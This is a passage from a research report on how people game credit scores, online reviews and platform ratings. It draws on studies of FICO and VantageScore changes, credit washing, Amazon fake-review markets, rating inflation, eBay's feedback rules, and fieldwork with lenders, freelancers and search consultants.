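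*FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement* (Baynes, 2026) reports that Classic FICO will remain in use until September 2028 if the current schedule holds. A limited group of lenders will start using FICO 10T in April of that year, after the pilot. The Federal Housing Administration's loan insurance, a separate government program, will move sooner, accepting both newer models for cases opened from January 1, 2027, according to Once. If Classic FICO retires on time, mortgage lenders will have used it for about 20 years after FICO designed a replacement to make piggybacking less profitable.

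When two scores are accepted, lenders and brokers can choose the higher one. Suppose a borrower's true quality corresponds to 680, and each score is equally likely to be 20 points too high or 20 too low, independently of the other. A lender that always uses the higher score will use 700 three times out of four and 660 otherwise, for an average of 690. That average is 10 points too high, even though no one has altered the borrower's file.

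Until October 1, 2026, lenders had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before calculating a loan's surcharge. Bolivar reports that both scores now use the same price table with no deduction. How much lenders will exploit the choice between them depends on whether they order both scores and how closely the two agree. Rocket Mortgage has said that VantageScore 4.0 saved borrowers an average of $1,600 at closing, not counting those who saved nothing. The loans are still too new to show whether defaults at a given score have risen.

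### Balance histories and the well-timed payment

Both newer mortgage models use trended data, which weakens the tactic of paying down a card just before the issuer reports the balance. The cardholder in the earlier example cut reported utilization from 95 to 45 percent with one early payment. If a model averaged 24 months of balances, the other 23 months at 95 percent would keep the average at about 93 percent. The cardholder would have to pay early every month for two years to bring the average down to 45 percent.

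This makes the feature much harder to game, as averages were in Nairobi. It also makes gaming harder to distinguish from real improvement, since anyone who can keep their reported balances low for two years probably has some spare money. The formulas are secret and may use the direction of balances as well as their level. An average would be unfair to someone who has just cleared a large debt for good, because the old balances would count for months. A model that rewarded falling balances would treat that person better but would give others a reason to go back to timing their repayments.

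The developers have published claims about accuracy and approval rates, but no measure of how much gaming trended data prevents. FICO says lenders could approve 5 percent more mortgages with FICO 10T without taking on more risk. In July 2026, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released historical FICO 10T scores for millions of loans they had bought from 2013 to 2025, so outsiders can now examine the model's predictions.

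Two features of these data probably make the new model look more accurate than it will be in use. All the borrowers had already obtained a loan, so the data exclude people whom lenders refused. Borrowers who gamed their scores were also aiming at Classic FICO and had no reason to manage two years of balances for a model that their mortgage lender did not use, so gaming has distorted the trended features in these files unusually little. Goodhart's law predicts that some of the measured advantage will disappear once borrowers learn how to raise their scores under the new models. A fair test would compare the model's accuracy on loans made before 2026 with its accuracy on loans made several years after borrowers and their advisers have adapted.

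Both models can also count rent payments when landlords report them. Reporting the rent of a tenant who has always paid on time adds true information and is not gaming. But it may favor tenants whose landlords report over equally reliable tenants whose landlords do not.

### False identity-theft disputes

American law lets victims of identity theft quickly have fraudulent debts blocked from their credit reports. Some borrowers falsely claim that their own unpaid debts resulted from identity theft, a practice lenders call credit washing. If the claim succeeds, a true record of default disappears and the score rises. Balance histories offer little protection against this, since a model can't use a record that is no longer in the file.

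The opinion piece *Lenders Should Stop Trusting Credit Scores Alone*, published on BadCredit.org, sets out the industry's case. The American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade group, has told Congress that washed scores conceal risky borrowers. The association says credit washing contributes substantially to $10.2 billion in fraud losses in vehicle finance. That total includes other kinds of fraud, and the piece does not give the share due to false disputes. The piece also blames scores' declining reliability on rules that keep small or recent medical debts off credit reports, but those rules apply to everyone and involve no gaming by borrowers.

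The piece advises lenders to rely less on scores and to check bank statements, expenses and actual debts. This would make false disputes less useful, because a clean credit report does not change an applicant's bank balance. It would also mean more work for honest applicants, particularly those whose income is irregular or hard to document.

Credit bureaus are trying to detect credit washing directly. In October 2026 TransUnion launched a score that estimates the risk that a borrower has gamed their credit score this way. It offers the new score to lenders as a way to detect fraud and to explain refusals as the law requires (McConvey, 2026, *TransUnion adds synthetic identity fraud, credit washing risk scores*).

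Mistakes in detecting false claims of identity theft would hurt real victims most. In an invented example, 10,000 people dispute debts as identity theft and 1,000 of them are lying. A detector that catches 80 percent of the liars and wrongly flags 5 percent of the real victims would flag 800 liars and 450 victims, so more than a third of the people it flagged would be telling the truth. A lender that refused everyone flagged would harm those 450 people for using a protection that Congress created for them, leaving them worse off than if nobody had filed a false claim. The share of flagged people who are real victims depends heavily on how common lying is, which cannot be determined from the industry's loss figures.

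### Products sold to build credit

Other products raise scores by creating a new record of payments. With a credit-builder loan, the lender holds the money in a locked account and releases it once the borrower has paid all the monthly instalments. The lender takes little risk, and the borrower's file gains a series of on-time payments. These payments are genuine evidence if they reflect an ability to keep up with debts, but they might be a poor guide to how the borrower would handle a loan they could spend at once.

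Burke, Jamison, Karlan and colleagues (2023), in *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, tested such a loan with about 1,500 members of a credit union in St. Louis by randomly making it easier for some of them to open one. On average, the loan had no detectable effect on members' scores or on whether they had a score. Members with no other loans did better with it, while those who already had loans did worse, apparently because the extra instalment made it harder to keep up with their other payments.

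The researchers also found that credit scores remained as predictive as before, even though people had bought a new feature. Members who fell behind were worse off for having tried to raise their scores, but the harm came from the cost of the product rather than a model update.

A borrower has to make every payment on a credit-builder loan personally, so the file shows if they cannot keep up. Piggybacking, in which someone buys a place on a stranger's account, shows only that the buyer could afford the fee. Lenders therefore have less reason to reduce the weight on a good credit-builder record, which unreliable borrowers find harder to obtain.

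### VantageScore 5.0

The newest general model is VantageScore 5.0, which was retrained on credit records from after 2020 and released in July 2026, according to Wolak (2026), in *VantageScore 5.0 launches as new tri-bureau credit score*. The company says version 5.0 predicts up to 9 percent better than version 3.0 for car loans and unsecured lending. That comparison does not show how much a lender already using version 4.0 would gain. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac do not accept version 5.0.

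Recent data should reflect how people have used credit since the pandemic. They will also include any false disputes and other gaming from those years, which may have affected the new weights. VantageScore has described the release as more accurate and stable, but has made no claim about gaming that an outsider could test.

### When lenders game the scores

Like borrowers, loan officers who are paid by the number of loans they make gain from a higher score. They often enter the information that the bank uses to compute its own internal score.

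Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) studied this in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, using about 240,000 consumer loan applications at a large European bank. The bank approved loans by score and rewarded officers for volume. Its computer recorded every attempt to score an application, including those the officer later redid with different inputs.

Loan officers reran the score much more often when the first attempt fell just short of the cut-off than when it just passed. Applicants on either side of the cut-off were nearly alike, so the difference suggests that officers wanted to get loans approved. When the bank moved its cut-off, the extra attempts shifted to applications just short of the new one. Some changes must have been honest corrections, since a first entry can contain mistakes. But loans that took more attempts were more likely to default than others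 with the same final score, which suggests that many of the changes made the score less accurate.

This is stronger evidence of gaming than anything available on piggybacking, because the bank's records include each change to the inputs as well as any eventual default. But it comes from one bank outside the United States, so it doesn't establish how common the practice is among American lenders. The borrowers may not have known that someone else was gaming their scores, and those approved this way could end up with debts they were unlikely to repay.

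A score can also become less predictive even when nobody changes an input. *The Failure of Models that Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) examined American subprime mortgages made from 1997 to 2006, when lenders increasingly sold their loans to investors. Investors saw a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value, but not what a loan officer might learn in conversation, such as whether the borrower's job was secure.

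Suppose half the applicants with a score of 620 have secure jobs, and 10 percent of them would default, compared with 20 percent of the other half. A lender that keeps its loans asks about jobs and approves only applicants with secure ones, so its borrowers at 620 default at a rate of 10 percent. Once the lender can sell every loan based on the score, it stops asking and approves everyone at 620. A model built on the earlier loans will still predict a default rate of 10 percent, but the actual rate rises to 15 percent, even though every credit file is accurate and no borrower has gamed the score.

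Rajan and colleagues found that as mortgage lenders sold more of their loans, interest rates came to depend more closely on the facts reported to investors and predicted default less well. A default model estimated on data from years when lenders sold few loans underpredicted later defaults, especially among borrowers for whom unreported information mattered most, such as those who had supplied few documents. House prices and the wider economy also changed in these years, but a general downturn would not by itself explain why the errors were concentrated among these borrowers.

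Borrowers with secure jobs also lost the chance of a lower rate. A lender that asked about their work could have charged them less than others with the same score, but a lender that looked only at the score charged both groups the same. The borrowers with secure jobs had not gamed the score, and they could not have regained the discount by changing their own credit files.

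## Platform data on ratings and reviews

Platforms rarely have an outcome like loan default to check ratings against, so researchers measuring gaming need another way to identify suspect ratings. They have used a platform's own review filter, the online groups where sellers recruit reviewers, and ratings that the seller never sees.

### Who buys fake reviews

Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, studied restaurant reviews on Yelp, a site where customers review local businesses. Yelp's software had filtered out roughly 16 percent of the reviews as suspicious, and they treated these as a stand-in for fakes. Restaurants were more likely to game their ratings when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chains, which benefit less from Yelp, were less likely to do so.

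A filter can flag genuine reviews and miss fake ones. If Yelp's software is more likely to flag reviews of little-known restaurants, it accounts for some of this pattern. Luca and Zervas therefore also looked at businesses that Yelp had caught in a sting asking for fake reviews, and found similar results.

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) documents the buying of fake reviews through direct observation. Many Amazon sellers recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups, so research assistants joined the groups and recorded which products the sellers were promoting. Over nine months in 2019 and 2020, they identified about 1,500 products. On a typical day in 2020, they found 23 such groups, with about 16,000 members each and 568 new requests per group.

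The reviewer buys the product, posts a five-star review and gets the money back. About 15 percent of products also came with a commission, averaging $6.24. Amazon labels the review as verified because the purchase is real.

The seller's main expense is therefore the product. Suppose a seller charges $30 for an item that costs $10 to make and deliver, and pays Amazon $5 in fees on each sale. The seller earns $15 on an ordinary sale and loses $15 when refunding a reviewer, so a fake review pays for itself if it brings in one extra sale.

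The products had a slightly higher average rating than comparable products, and only 94 of them were in their first month on Amazon. Almost none came from well-known brands, although big brands might use channels that the assistants could not enter.

### What fake reviews do for sales

After sellers began recruiting paid reviewers, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled and estimated sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week. Some of those units went to the reviewers. Many sellers also cut prices and advertised more at the same time, so these figures alone don't show that the reviews caused the increase in sales.

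In mid-March 2020 Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual without announcing it, which gave He and colleagues a better test. Sellers of 74 products had started recruiting reviewers around that date, and their products gained almost no reviews. The researchers compared these products with a matched group, similar in age, ratings and number of reviews, whose sellers had recruited at other times.

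The study measured sales by Amazon's sales rank, where a lower number is better. Among products caught in the purge, rank numbers rose by about 22 percent, probably because sellers tend to recruit fake reviewers when sales are already falling. Rank numbers for the other products were about 31 percent lower than they would have been without the fakes. (The draft gives 45.5 percent, which is the same gap as a percentage of the lower number.) A product ranked 20,000th would have slipped to about 24,400th without fake reviews and climbed to about 16,800th with them.

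The estimate is based on 74 products in the first weeks of the pandemic, when demand for some goods changed abruptly. He et al. repeated the comparison using false purge dates four weeks before and four weeks after the real one and found no such gap, which makes a coincidence less likely.

The 74 sellers had refunded customers for reviews that did not help them, which is the mildest harm an update can do. Most sellers fared better. Amazon eventually deleted about 43 percent of the reviews on products whose sellers had recruited reviewers, but it took more than 100 days on average, and most campaigns lasted less than a month. The products also kept their better position in search results for at least two months after recruiting stopped. He and colleagues suggest that Amazon could use its search ranking to punish these sellers, which it did not appear to be doing.

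Amazon also deleted about 23 percent of reviews on the comparison products. Some of these may have been fakes that the assistants never saw, and others may have been honest reviews that Amazon removed by mistake. Outsiders can't tell how many were fake and how many were honest.

When sellers stopped recruiting, sales fell and ratings dropped below their starting level. The share of one-star reviews rose by about 70 percent. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days, more than a fifth of ratings were one-star two months later.

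Dellarocas (2006) showed that under some conditions the best sellers would buy the most fake reviews, which would work like advertising and help shoppers find good products. The later ratings are evidence against this, and fit Frankel and Kartik's suggestion that sellers who pay for reviews may also cut corners on the product. However, some buyers may have given one star because the inflated rating led them to expect too much, so the ratings are stronger evidence that buyers were disappointed than that the products were worse than their rivals.

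### Honest sellers and hostile rivals

In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024) estimated how fake reviews affect everyone else. They took the products from the Facebook groups and their close competitors, surveyed shoppers about how common they thought fake reviews were, and modeled how people choose products. They then simulated Amazon without fake reviews.

In the simulations, fake reviews let the typical seller who bought them charge $0.23 more and led the typical honest seller to charge $0.06 less. Shoppers lost about $0.24 on balance, or 1 percent of the median purchase price. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* cites a 2025 version of the paper, in which unit sales rose 27.2 percent for sellers who bought fake reviews and fell 4.4 percent for honest sellers.

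Fake reviews also make shoppers suspicious of honest sellers. People in the survey had a reasonable idea of how common fakes were but were bad at telling which products had them, and reading the reviews didn't help. They were especially suspicious of five-star ratings, although a high rating is a poor sign of gaming. An honest seller with an excellent record is therefore like the people who honestly scored 70 in example 2, whose scores the lender marked down because others had inflated theirs. According to UCLA Anderson Review, this mistrust hurts honest sellers more than the fakes do.

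Gandhi and colleagues found that Amazon would lose a little revenue if it eliminated both fake reviews and shoppers' mistrust of reviews. It would lose more if it removed the fakes without shoppers knowing, because it would give up the extra sales they generate without gaining any trust. Amazon does police reviews, so short-run revenue can't be its only concern, but the result may help explain why it deletes fake reviews so late.

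Rivals can also attack honest sellers. Luca and Zervas found that restaurants facing more competition received more unfavorable fake reviews. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024) reports that Amazon sellers in the Facebook groups bought only positive ones. The benefit of an attack on Amazon is spread over many products. Suppose a burst of false one-star reviews makes a seller lose 20 sales. If the seller is a restaurant and the attacker is its only nearby competitor, the attacker might pick up most of them. If the seller offers a phone charger with 40 equally close substitutes, an attacker selling one of those would expect to gain half a sale. Attackers may also hire help outside these groups, so their absence from the groups doesn't prove that attacks are rare.

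If a platform removes sellers whose products have fake five-star reviews, it could give sellers a reason to buy such reviews for a competitor's products. The platform can delete a fake review without knowing who paid for it, but it needs to know that before it can fairly remove the seller.

### Why ratings rise without better work

Ratings can lose their meaning even if nobody pays for them. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, show that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose over time in five online marketplaces. Their 2020 draft gives figures for one of these, a platform where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming. The average rating there rose from 3.74 stars at the beginning of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of jobs with a perfect five stars rose from 33 to 85 percent.

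To check whether ratings rose because freelancers got better, the researchers trained a model on early written comments to predict the number of stars from the words, then applied it to later comments. The comments had become warmer, but the stars had risen much more. By this measure, over half of the increase across six years was inflation. Employers who called a freelancer's work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

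For ten months the platform also asked employers for a private rating that neither the freelancer nor other employers would see. About 15 percent of employers said privately that they probably or definitely would not hire the freelancer again, while fewer than 4 percent gave three stars or less in public. Of those who said they definitely would not rehire, 28 percent still gave at least four stars publicly. Over that period, private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose.

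Filippas and colleagues attribute the rise in ratings to employers' reluctance to give bad ones. The freelancer may complain, and many employers don't want to damage someone's prospects. This reluctance grows as the average goes up. Suppose an employer considers four stars fair for decent work. In early 2007 that was above average and would have helped the freelancer. Between 2014 and May 2016, only about 9 percent of jobs received four stars or less, so the same rating put the freelancer near the bottom. A kind employer therefore gives five stars, which raises the average again and makes four stars look even worse.

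The platform then began to publish the private ratings, averaged in batches so that freelancers could not tell who had given which. Employers had little reason to fear retaliation, but a low rating could now make it harder for a freelancer to find work. The private ratings began to rise immediately, while the written comments changed little. This suggests that employers inflate ratings largely to avoid harming freelancers. It is also an example of Goodhart's law, since the private ratings were informative only while they had no consequences for freelancers.

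In this case the raters raised the scores, and freelancers could be put at a disadvantage without having gamed anything. Someone with a long record of honest fours from 2007 would look worse than a newcomer with a few inflated fives. The platform partly addressed this by showing the score for the last six months more prominently than the lifetime score.

### eBay takes away the power to retaliate

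Fear of retaliation was a bigger problem on eBay, where buyers and sellers used to rate each other openly. A seller could wait for the buyer's rating and respond to a bad one with a bad rating. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018), in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, examined all of eBay's electronics sales from July 2007 to July 2009. Before the rules changed, sellers gave a negative or neutral rating in 37 percent of cases where the buyer had already given them one, and in 0.04 percent of cases where the buyer's rating was positive. The threat of retaliation kept sellers' ratings high without better service, so it was a form of gaming.

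In May 2008, eBay stopped sellers from leaving buyers anything but positive ratings. This made it safer for buyers to complain, so comparing the number of bad ratings before and after the change would be a poor test of whether service improved. In *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) instead used a second set of ratings, which eBay had introduced in 2007. Buyers gave sellers one to five stars on things like shipping speed, and eBay published only the averages, so sellers could not tell who had rated them poorly. The rules for these ratings did not change in 2008.

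Klein and colleagues followed nearly 15,000 users who had offered items for sale in May 2007. After the change, the average seller's rating rose by 0.058 stars, from 4.706 to 4.764. Ratings were so bunched together that this small rise was equivalent to moving from about the 40th to the 60th percentile. Ratings rose by 0.090 stars for sellers who had been below the median and by 0.032 for those above it.

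Klein and colleagues found no increase in the rate at which sellers left eBay. In a sample of 470 earlier complaints, buyers had mostly objected to poor communication or items that never arrived, which a seller can usually fix easily. The researchers concluded that sellers who lost the power to retaliate chose to give better service.

Hui and colleagues studied the same change and reached a different conclusion. They attribute 49 to 77 percent of the improvement to weak sellers leaving or selling less. Their method separates changes in quality from changes in market share, as an invented example shows:

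| Seller | Sales before | Bad sales before | Sales after | Bad sales after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 800 | 8 (1%) | 900 | 9 (1%) |
| Weak | 200 | 20 (10%) | 100 | 7 (7%) |

Bad sales fall by 12, from 28 to 16. If neither seller had improved, the shift of 100 sales from the weak seller to the good one would have reduced bad sales by 9. The weak seller's better service accounts for the other 3. Three-quarters of the improvement therefore comes from the shift in sales, even though neither seller has left the market.

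Hui and colleagues also object that Klein and colleagues' sample included only sellers who had been on eBay for at least a year before the change, and that established sellers are less likely to quit. When Hui and colleagues applied their own method to that sample, the share due to weak sellers losing business was still 48 to 58 percent. Klein and colleagues had looked for a drop in weaker sellers' activity and found none, so the two teams disagree about whether weaker sellers lost business as well as about how to define leaving.

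Both teams agree that buyers got better service. The best evidence may be the 17 percent fall in formal disputes, which generous ratings cannot explain. Weak sellers lost sales after the update, but neither study shows that they ended up worse off than if retaliation had never been possible.

The change also hurt honest sellers, who could no longer warn others about a bad buyer. A buyer could now threaten a seller with a bad rating without risking one in return. eBay separately made other changes to address sellers' worries about such abuse, so some of the gaming may have moved from sellers to buyers.

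The two studies also show how much researchers depend on the data a platform makes available. Klein and colleagues collected their data from public web pages and had to stop about a year after the change, when eBay began asking anyone who downloaded many pages to solve CAPTCHAs. Hui and colleagues, one of whom gave an eBay email address, had records of every sale and dispute.

Members of both teams later worked together on *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2023). They fitted a model to eBay data and found that after 25 transactions, ratings predict a seller's type correctly more than 95 percent of the time. If the model is right, a system in which nearly every rating is positive can still distinguish between types of seller, because the rare negative ratings are very informative. A freelancer with only three or four jobs would benefit less from such a system.

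### Amazon removes sellers

Amazon banned rewards for reviews in 2016 and reserved the right to suspend sellers who manipulated reviews, according to Which?'s *Amazon suspends China-based brands linked to fake review activity* (2021). In 2021 it began enforcing this policy against large sellers. Caixin's *Chinese Sellers Cry Politics in Amazon Ban Over Fake Reviews* (2021) reports that between the end of April and early July, Amazon suspended nearly 300 Chinese accounts with combined sales of over $1 billion a year. By September, Amazon had acknowledged banning more than 600 Chinese brands with over 3,000 accounts, according to The Wire China's *Package Deal* (2021).

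The total is disputed. The China Guys' *Amazon's China Crackdown* cites a trade association in Shenzhen that counted over 50,000 banned accounts and $15.4 billion in lost sales by July. The association represents sellers, and its figure may include accounts that Amazon closed for other reasons. Amazon's figure covers only what the company chose to announce.

For most of the rule's five years, a seller who broke it risked little more than losing some reviews, months after those reviews had helped sales. Now the seller could lose the whole account, including every honest review. Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's Crackdown on Chinese Sellers* describes one suspended brand, the toothbrush maker Fairywill, that had over 75,000 reviews averaging 4.5 stars and regularly outsold Philips and Oral-B. Caixin reports that another company's subsidiary had 130 million yuan (about $20 million) frozen.

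A penalty of this size can create a trap in the strict sense. Suppose a seller would earn $100,000 a year honestly and makes an extra $50,000 a year from fake reviews. After two years the seller is $100,000 ahead. If Amazon then closes the account, one year of lost honest profit wipes out the gain. A seller whose product would never have sold without fake reviews has no honest profit to lose, so the closure only stops further gains. There are no public data on how many of the banned brands were of each kind.

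Some sellers accused Amazon of singling out Chinese companies. Amazon said that its crackdown was global, and Caixin found no evidence that Amazon was more likely to suspend Chinese rule-breakers than American ones. Neither statement shows how many suspended sellers were innocent, and Amazon's announcement did not include the number of mistaken suspensions.

The removals clearly made gaming riskier for large brands, but it is harder to say whether they made it less common. NDTV quotes a small seller who admitted paying for reviews after the crackdown because competitors did the same: "I have to do it, too." This is one anonymous post, but the seller describes the same problem the borrowers face in example 1, where anyone who stops gaming while others continue falls behind.

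Action against the recruiters has had mixed results. *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021) found over 100 Facebook groups for paid reviews, the largest with nearly 200,000 members, and reports that Facebook took most of them down after Amazon sued. He et al. had earlier observed that when Facebook deleted such groups, new ones quickly replaced them.

### Machine-written reviews and shopping agents

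The reviews in all these studies date from before 2022, when AI chatbots that can write a convincing review in seconds became widely available. The data therefore can't show how many reviews machines write now, but they do indicate where AI-written text should matter most. On Amazon, the main expense of a fake review was the product that the reviewer kept, so getting the text for free saves the seller little. The saving is greater on sites that don't require a purchase, where a language model makes it cheaper to produce fakes in bulk. Filippas and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Mayzlin and others of two travel sites, TripAdvisor, where anyone could review a hotel, and Expedia, which accepted reviews only from customers.

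Wording was an unreliable sign of a fake review even when people wrote the fakes. He et al. found that the reviews Amazon deleted were longer on average and had more photos than other reviews, whereas Yelp's filter had tended to let longer reviews through. Machine writing makes wording even less useful. A satisfied customer may also ask a chatbot to tidy up an honest review, which a detector of machine-written text would flag along with the fakes.

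Written comments may also become a worse measure of rating inflation. Filippas and colleagues could compare star ratings with comments because employers' comments still reflected what they thought of the work. If employers use chatbots to write polite comments, the comments could become inflated as quickly as the star ratings.

Patterns among reviewers should hold up better than patterns in the text. The paid reviewers in *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* belonged to six recruiting groups on average, so the same people may review products for many unrelated sellers. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* looks for products linked by shared reviewers. These links remain visible whether a person or a machine wrote the reviews. To hide them, a seller would need reviewers who work for no other seller, and such reviewers are harder to get than well-written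 reviews.

UCLA Anderson Review reports that one test that targets reviewers is 93 percent accurate. Like the detector of false identity-theft claims, it could still flag many honest people. If 100 of 1,000 products had fake reviews and the test was right 93 percent of the time for products with and without them, about two in five flagged products would have no fake reviews. A platform could reasonably use such a test to choose which reviews to inspect or count less in its ranking, but it would need more evidence before removing a seller.

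AI agents that shop for people could make fake reviews more or less profitable. The people Gandhi and colleagues surveyed gave little weight to the number of reviews, one of the best signs that a rating is credible, and often favored expensive products or ones whose sellers had paid for a prominent position. An agent could avoid these mistakes, and could check for shared reviewers if the platform gave it the data. But an agent that simply picked the highest average rating would be fooled by fake reviews more consistently than a suspicious human. If millions of people used the same agent, sellers would also have more to gain from learning which features it relied on.

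The products from the Facebook groups would make a good test, because researchers know which sellers recruited reviewers. Researchers could show agents the same products with and without the reviews that Amazon later deleted, and measure how often the agents' choices changed.

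## Fieldwork with scored people and score-makers

Platform records can show that a seller's reviews doubled in a month, but they rarely show what the seller thought about it or how the platform's staff decided what looked suspicious. To learn that, researchers have to spend time with the people involved, as they have in four projects with lenders in Nairobi, freelancers on an online labor platform, savings groups in the San Francisco Bay Area and British consultants who help websites rank higher in search results.

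### Who the researchers talked to

*Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) reports on nine months of fieldwork in Nairobi, from February to November 2025. The first author lived there during that time, observed four startups that build credit scores, and attended 11 industry events. The team also recorded 32 interviews with 30 people who worked in data science, banking, consulting, policy and investment. The study lists no borrowers among the interviewees, so its account of borrowers' tactics comes from people who try to stop those tactics.

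*The Invisible Cage* (Rahman, 2021) draws on more than three years of interviews, archives and observation on a platform where clients hire freelancers. *Playing the credit score game* (Kear, 2017) studies lending circles, groups whose members save and borrow together, partly to build credit scores. Malte Ziewitz did fieldwork with search consultants for a 2019 study. *Rethinking Gaming* (Kozlowska, 2021) summarizes that study and applies it to other scoring systems.

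None of these projects can show how common gaming is. The Nairobi fieldwork, for example, grew out of a LinkedIn message from a researcher at one of the startups, and people found through such contacts do not represent lenders or borrowers in general. Even a random sample of 30 borrowers would reveal little. If six admitted to gaming, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 39 percent, and others might have kept quiet. *Critical companionship* (2021), a paper on how to study scored people, adds that scoring goes on in the background long before it matters to anyone, so many people have little to tell an interviewer about it.

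### What people know about the rule

A data scientist at a large Kenyan bank told Mwesigwa and colleagues that the bank had based loan limits partly on how busy a customer's account was. The bank then realized that customers who understood this could raise their limits by moving money through their accounts. The same money can pass through an account many times, so activity can increase without income increasing.

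The bank responded by capping how much account activity could raise a customer's limit, no matter how often the customer repeated the tactic. It also began checking what customers could afford and basing the final score 85 percent on the credit bureau score and 15 percent on its internal score.

This mix reduces the reward for gaming the internal score. In an invented example where both scores run from 0 to 100, a customer has a bureau score of 60 and an internal score of 40, so the final score is 0.85 × 60 + 0.15 × 40 = 57. If the customer doubles the internal score to 80 by moving money around, the final score rises only to 63, and a perfect internal score would raise it only to 66.

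The bank's cap works like the lower weight that Frankel and Kartik recommend, and it has a similar drawback. A draft report prepared for the World Bank found that Kenyan credit bureaus cover only about 40 percent of small and medium-sized businesses. A trader with growing sales and little or no bureau record may have few other ways to show that they can repay. The cap limits how much their account activity can count, just as strictly as it does for someone who passes the same money back and forth.

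Even after a customer learns the rule, it may also soon change. A data scientist at a large bank said the bank updated its models for existing customers every month, whereas American builders typically re-estimated theirs every couple of years. The reason was drift, the loss of accuracy as people's behavior changes. Gaming can cause drift, but so can a rise in food prices, and the interviews do not separate the two. One startup, called Moonshot in the study, updated less often because it trusted its understanding of borrowers' psychology more than constant retraining. The study did not follow any borrowers through an update, so it cannot show whether monthly changes left people who had gamed the old model worse off.

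The score-makers were often unsure what predicted repayment. A consultant who worked on some of Kenya's first digital credit scores described the early rules as "expert guesswork", because a new loan product has no past borrowers to learn from. Moonshot's first model relied mainly on how much money had passed through people's accounts in the previous six months, and only about 20 percent of the borrowers it approved repaid. According to Moonshot, people with a lot of money coming and going often borrowed from five or six lenders at once, were not bothered by small late fees and repaid when it suited them. The amount of money passing through an account seems to have been a poor guide to repayment even without gaming, though a lender that saw such results in an established product might have blamed gaming.

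The freelance platform Rahman studied replaced its open rating with a score whose formula it deliberately kept secret. *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2021), Rahman's own summary of the study, explains that the old rating was easy to game and that nearly every freelancer had close to five stars, so the platform could no longer use it to match clients with suitable freelancers. Research on rating inflation found that clients' reluctance to give bad ratings can also push nearly all ratings close to the top.

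Even the most successful freelancers could not work out the new formula. When a project ended, some scores rose, some fell although nothing seemed to have gone wrong, and others stayed the same. Freelancers who thought they had found a pattern struggled to confirm it, because the formula had since changed or because other freelancers' scores did not fit it. *Invisible cages*, an earlier dissertation by Rahman (2019), calls the result "superstitious reactivity", since people changed what they did without being able to check whether it helped.

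A rough calculation shows why it was so hard for freelancers to learn from experience. Suppose a freelancer's score typically moves by about 4 points after a job for reasons they cannot see, and replying to clients faster adds 3 points. The freelancer would need to compare about 28 jobs with fast replies and 28 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect by the usual statistical standard. At two jobs a month, this would take more than two years, and the platform might change the formula in the meantime. Freelancers could learn faster by pooling their results, as the simulated loan applicants of Ghalme and colleagues did, but only if the same formula applied to all of them.

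Search consultants know more, because search engines publish guidelines on which techniques they accept. But the ranking formula is secret, so the consultants keep testing what works. Ziewitz's essay for the Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Shady Cultures* cites an estimate that American companies spent $2.74 billion on search optimization in 2014. In *Interrupting Platforms*, Ziewitz notes that consultants have more recently started helping clients rank in chatbots as well.

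### Whether they see it as cheating

Members of lending circles generally regard raising their scores as a good deed. In a typical circle, ten people might each pay in $100 a month, and each month a different member takes the $1,000. Such groups are much older than credit scores, and their payments traditionally don't appear in credit files. The Boston Fed's *Social Lending Improving Credit for the Underbanked* describes how Mission Asset Fund, a San Francisco nonprofit, turned the arrangement into formal loans in 2008 and began reporting the monthly payments to credit bureaus.

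For *Moral Economies of Financial Self-Care* (2016), Kear took part in circles run by several Bay Area nonprofits and interviewed members at length. Many members and organizers believed that better individual scores helped the whole community, partly by freeing people from payday lenders and other expensive sources of credit. Kear's 2017 study describes members and their advocates as responding to the "blind spots and biases" of credit scoring. Kear calls some of the ways they create new data "compensatory" and others "transgressive."

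Reporting payments people already make is no more gaming than reporting rent. The case is less clear for someone who joins a circle only to create a record. The member who takes the $1,000 in the last month has in effect only saved, while the member who took it in the first month has borrowed $900 and paid it back. If the bureau receives a record of ten monthly payments for each, a lender cannot tell them apart. Still, both members had to keep up the payments, as they would with a credit-builder loan.

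KQED's *Changing Lives by Building Credit History* reports that San Francisco State University researchers found an average rise of 19 points among Mission Asset Fund participants who already had credit scores. Participants choose to join, so some of this rise might have happened anyway. The St. Louis experiment, which randomly encouraged people to take out credit-builder loans, found no average gain.

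The same steps can also have a political meaning. In 2012 Strike Debt, an offshoot of Occupy Wall Street, published a manual for people in debt. Kear found its advice on repairing a credit score almost identical to that of professional financial counselors, except that the manual presented the steps as resistance to an unjust system of surveillance. A lender that looked only at credit files could not distinguish the protesters from the counselors' clients.

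Search consultants draw a finer line between gaming and acceptable practice. Search engines treat links from other websites as a sign that a page is worth reading, so more links usually mean a higher rank. Ziewitz explains in *Shady Cultures* that a company may pay to build an audience that then links to its site, but paying for the links themselves counts as gaming. Both cost money and raise the rank, but in the first case other people still decide for themselves whether to link. This matches the distinction between gaming and improvement fairly well, since an audience that links by choice must have found something of interest. However, the line keeps moving, and the search engine's operator ultimately decides where it lies. Ziewitz calls the consultants' constant effort to stay on the right side of it "ethical work", and Kozlowska notes that trading links rather than buying them may fall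 in a grey area.

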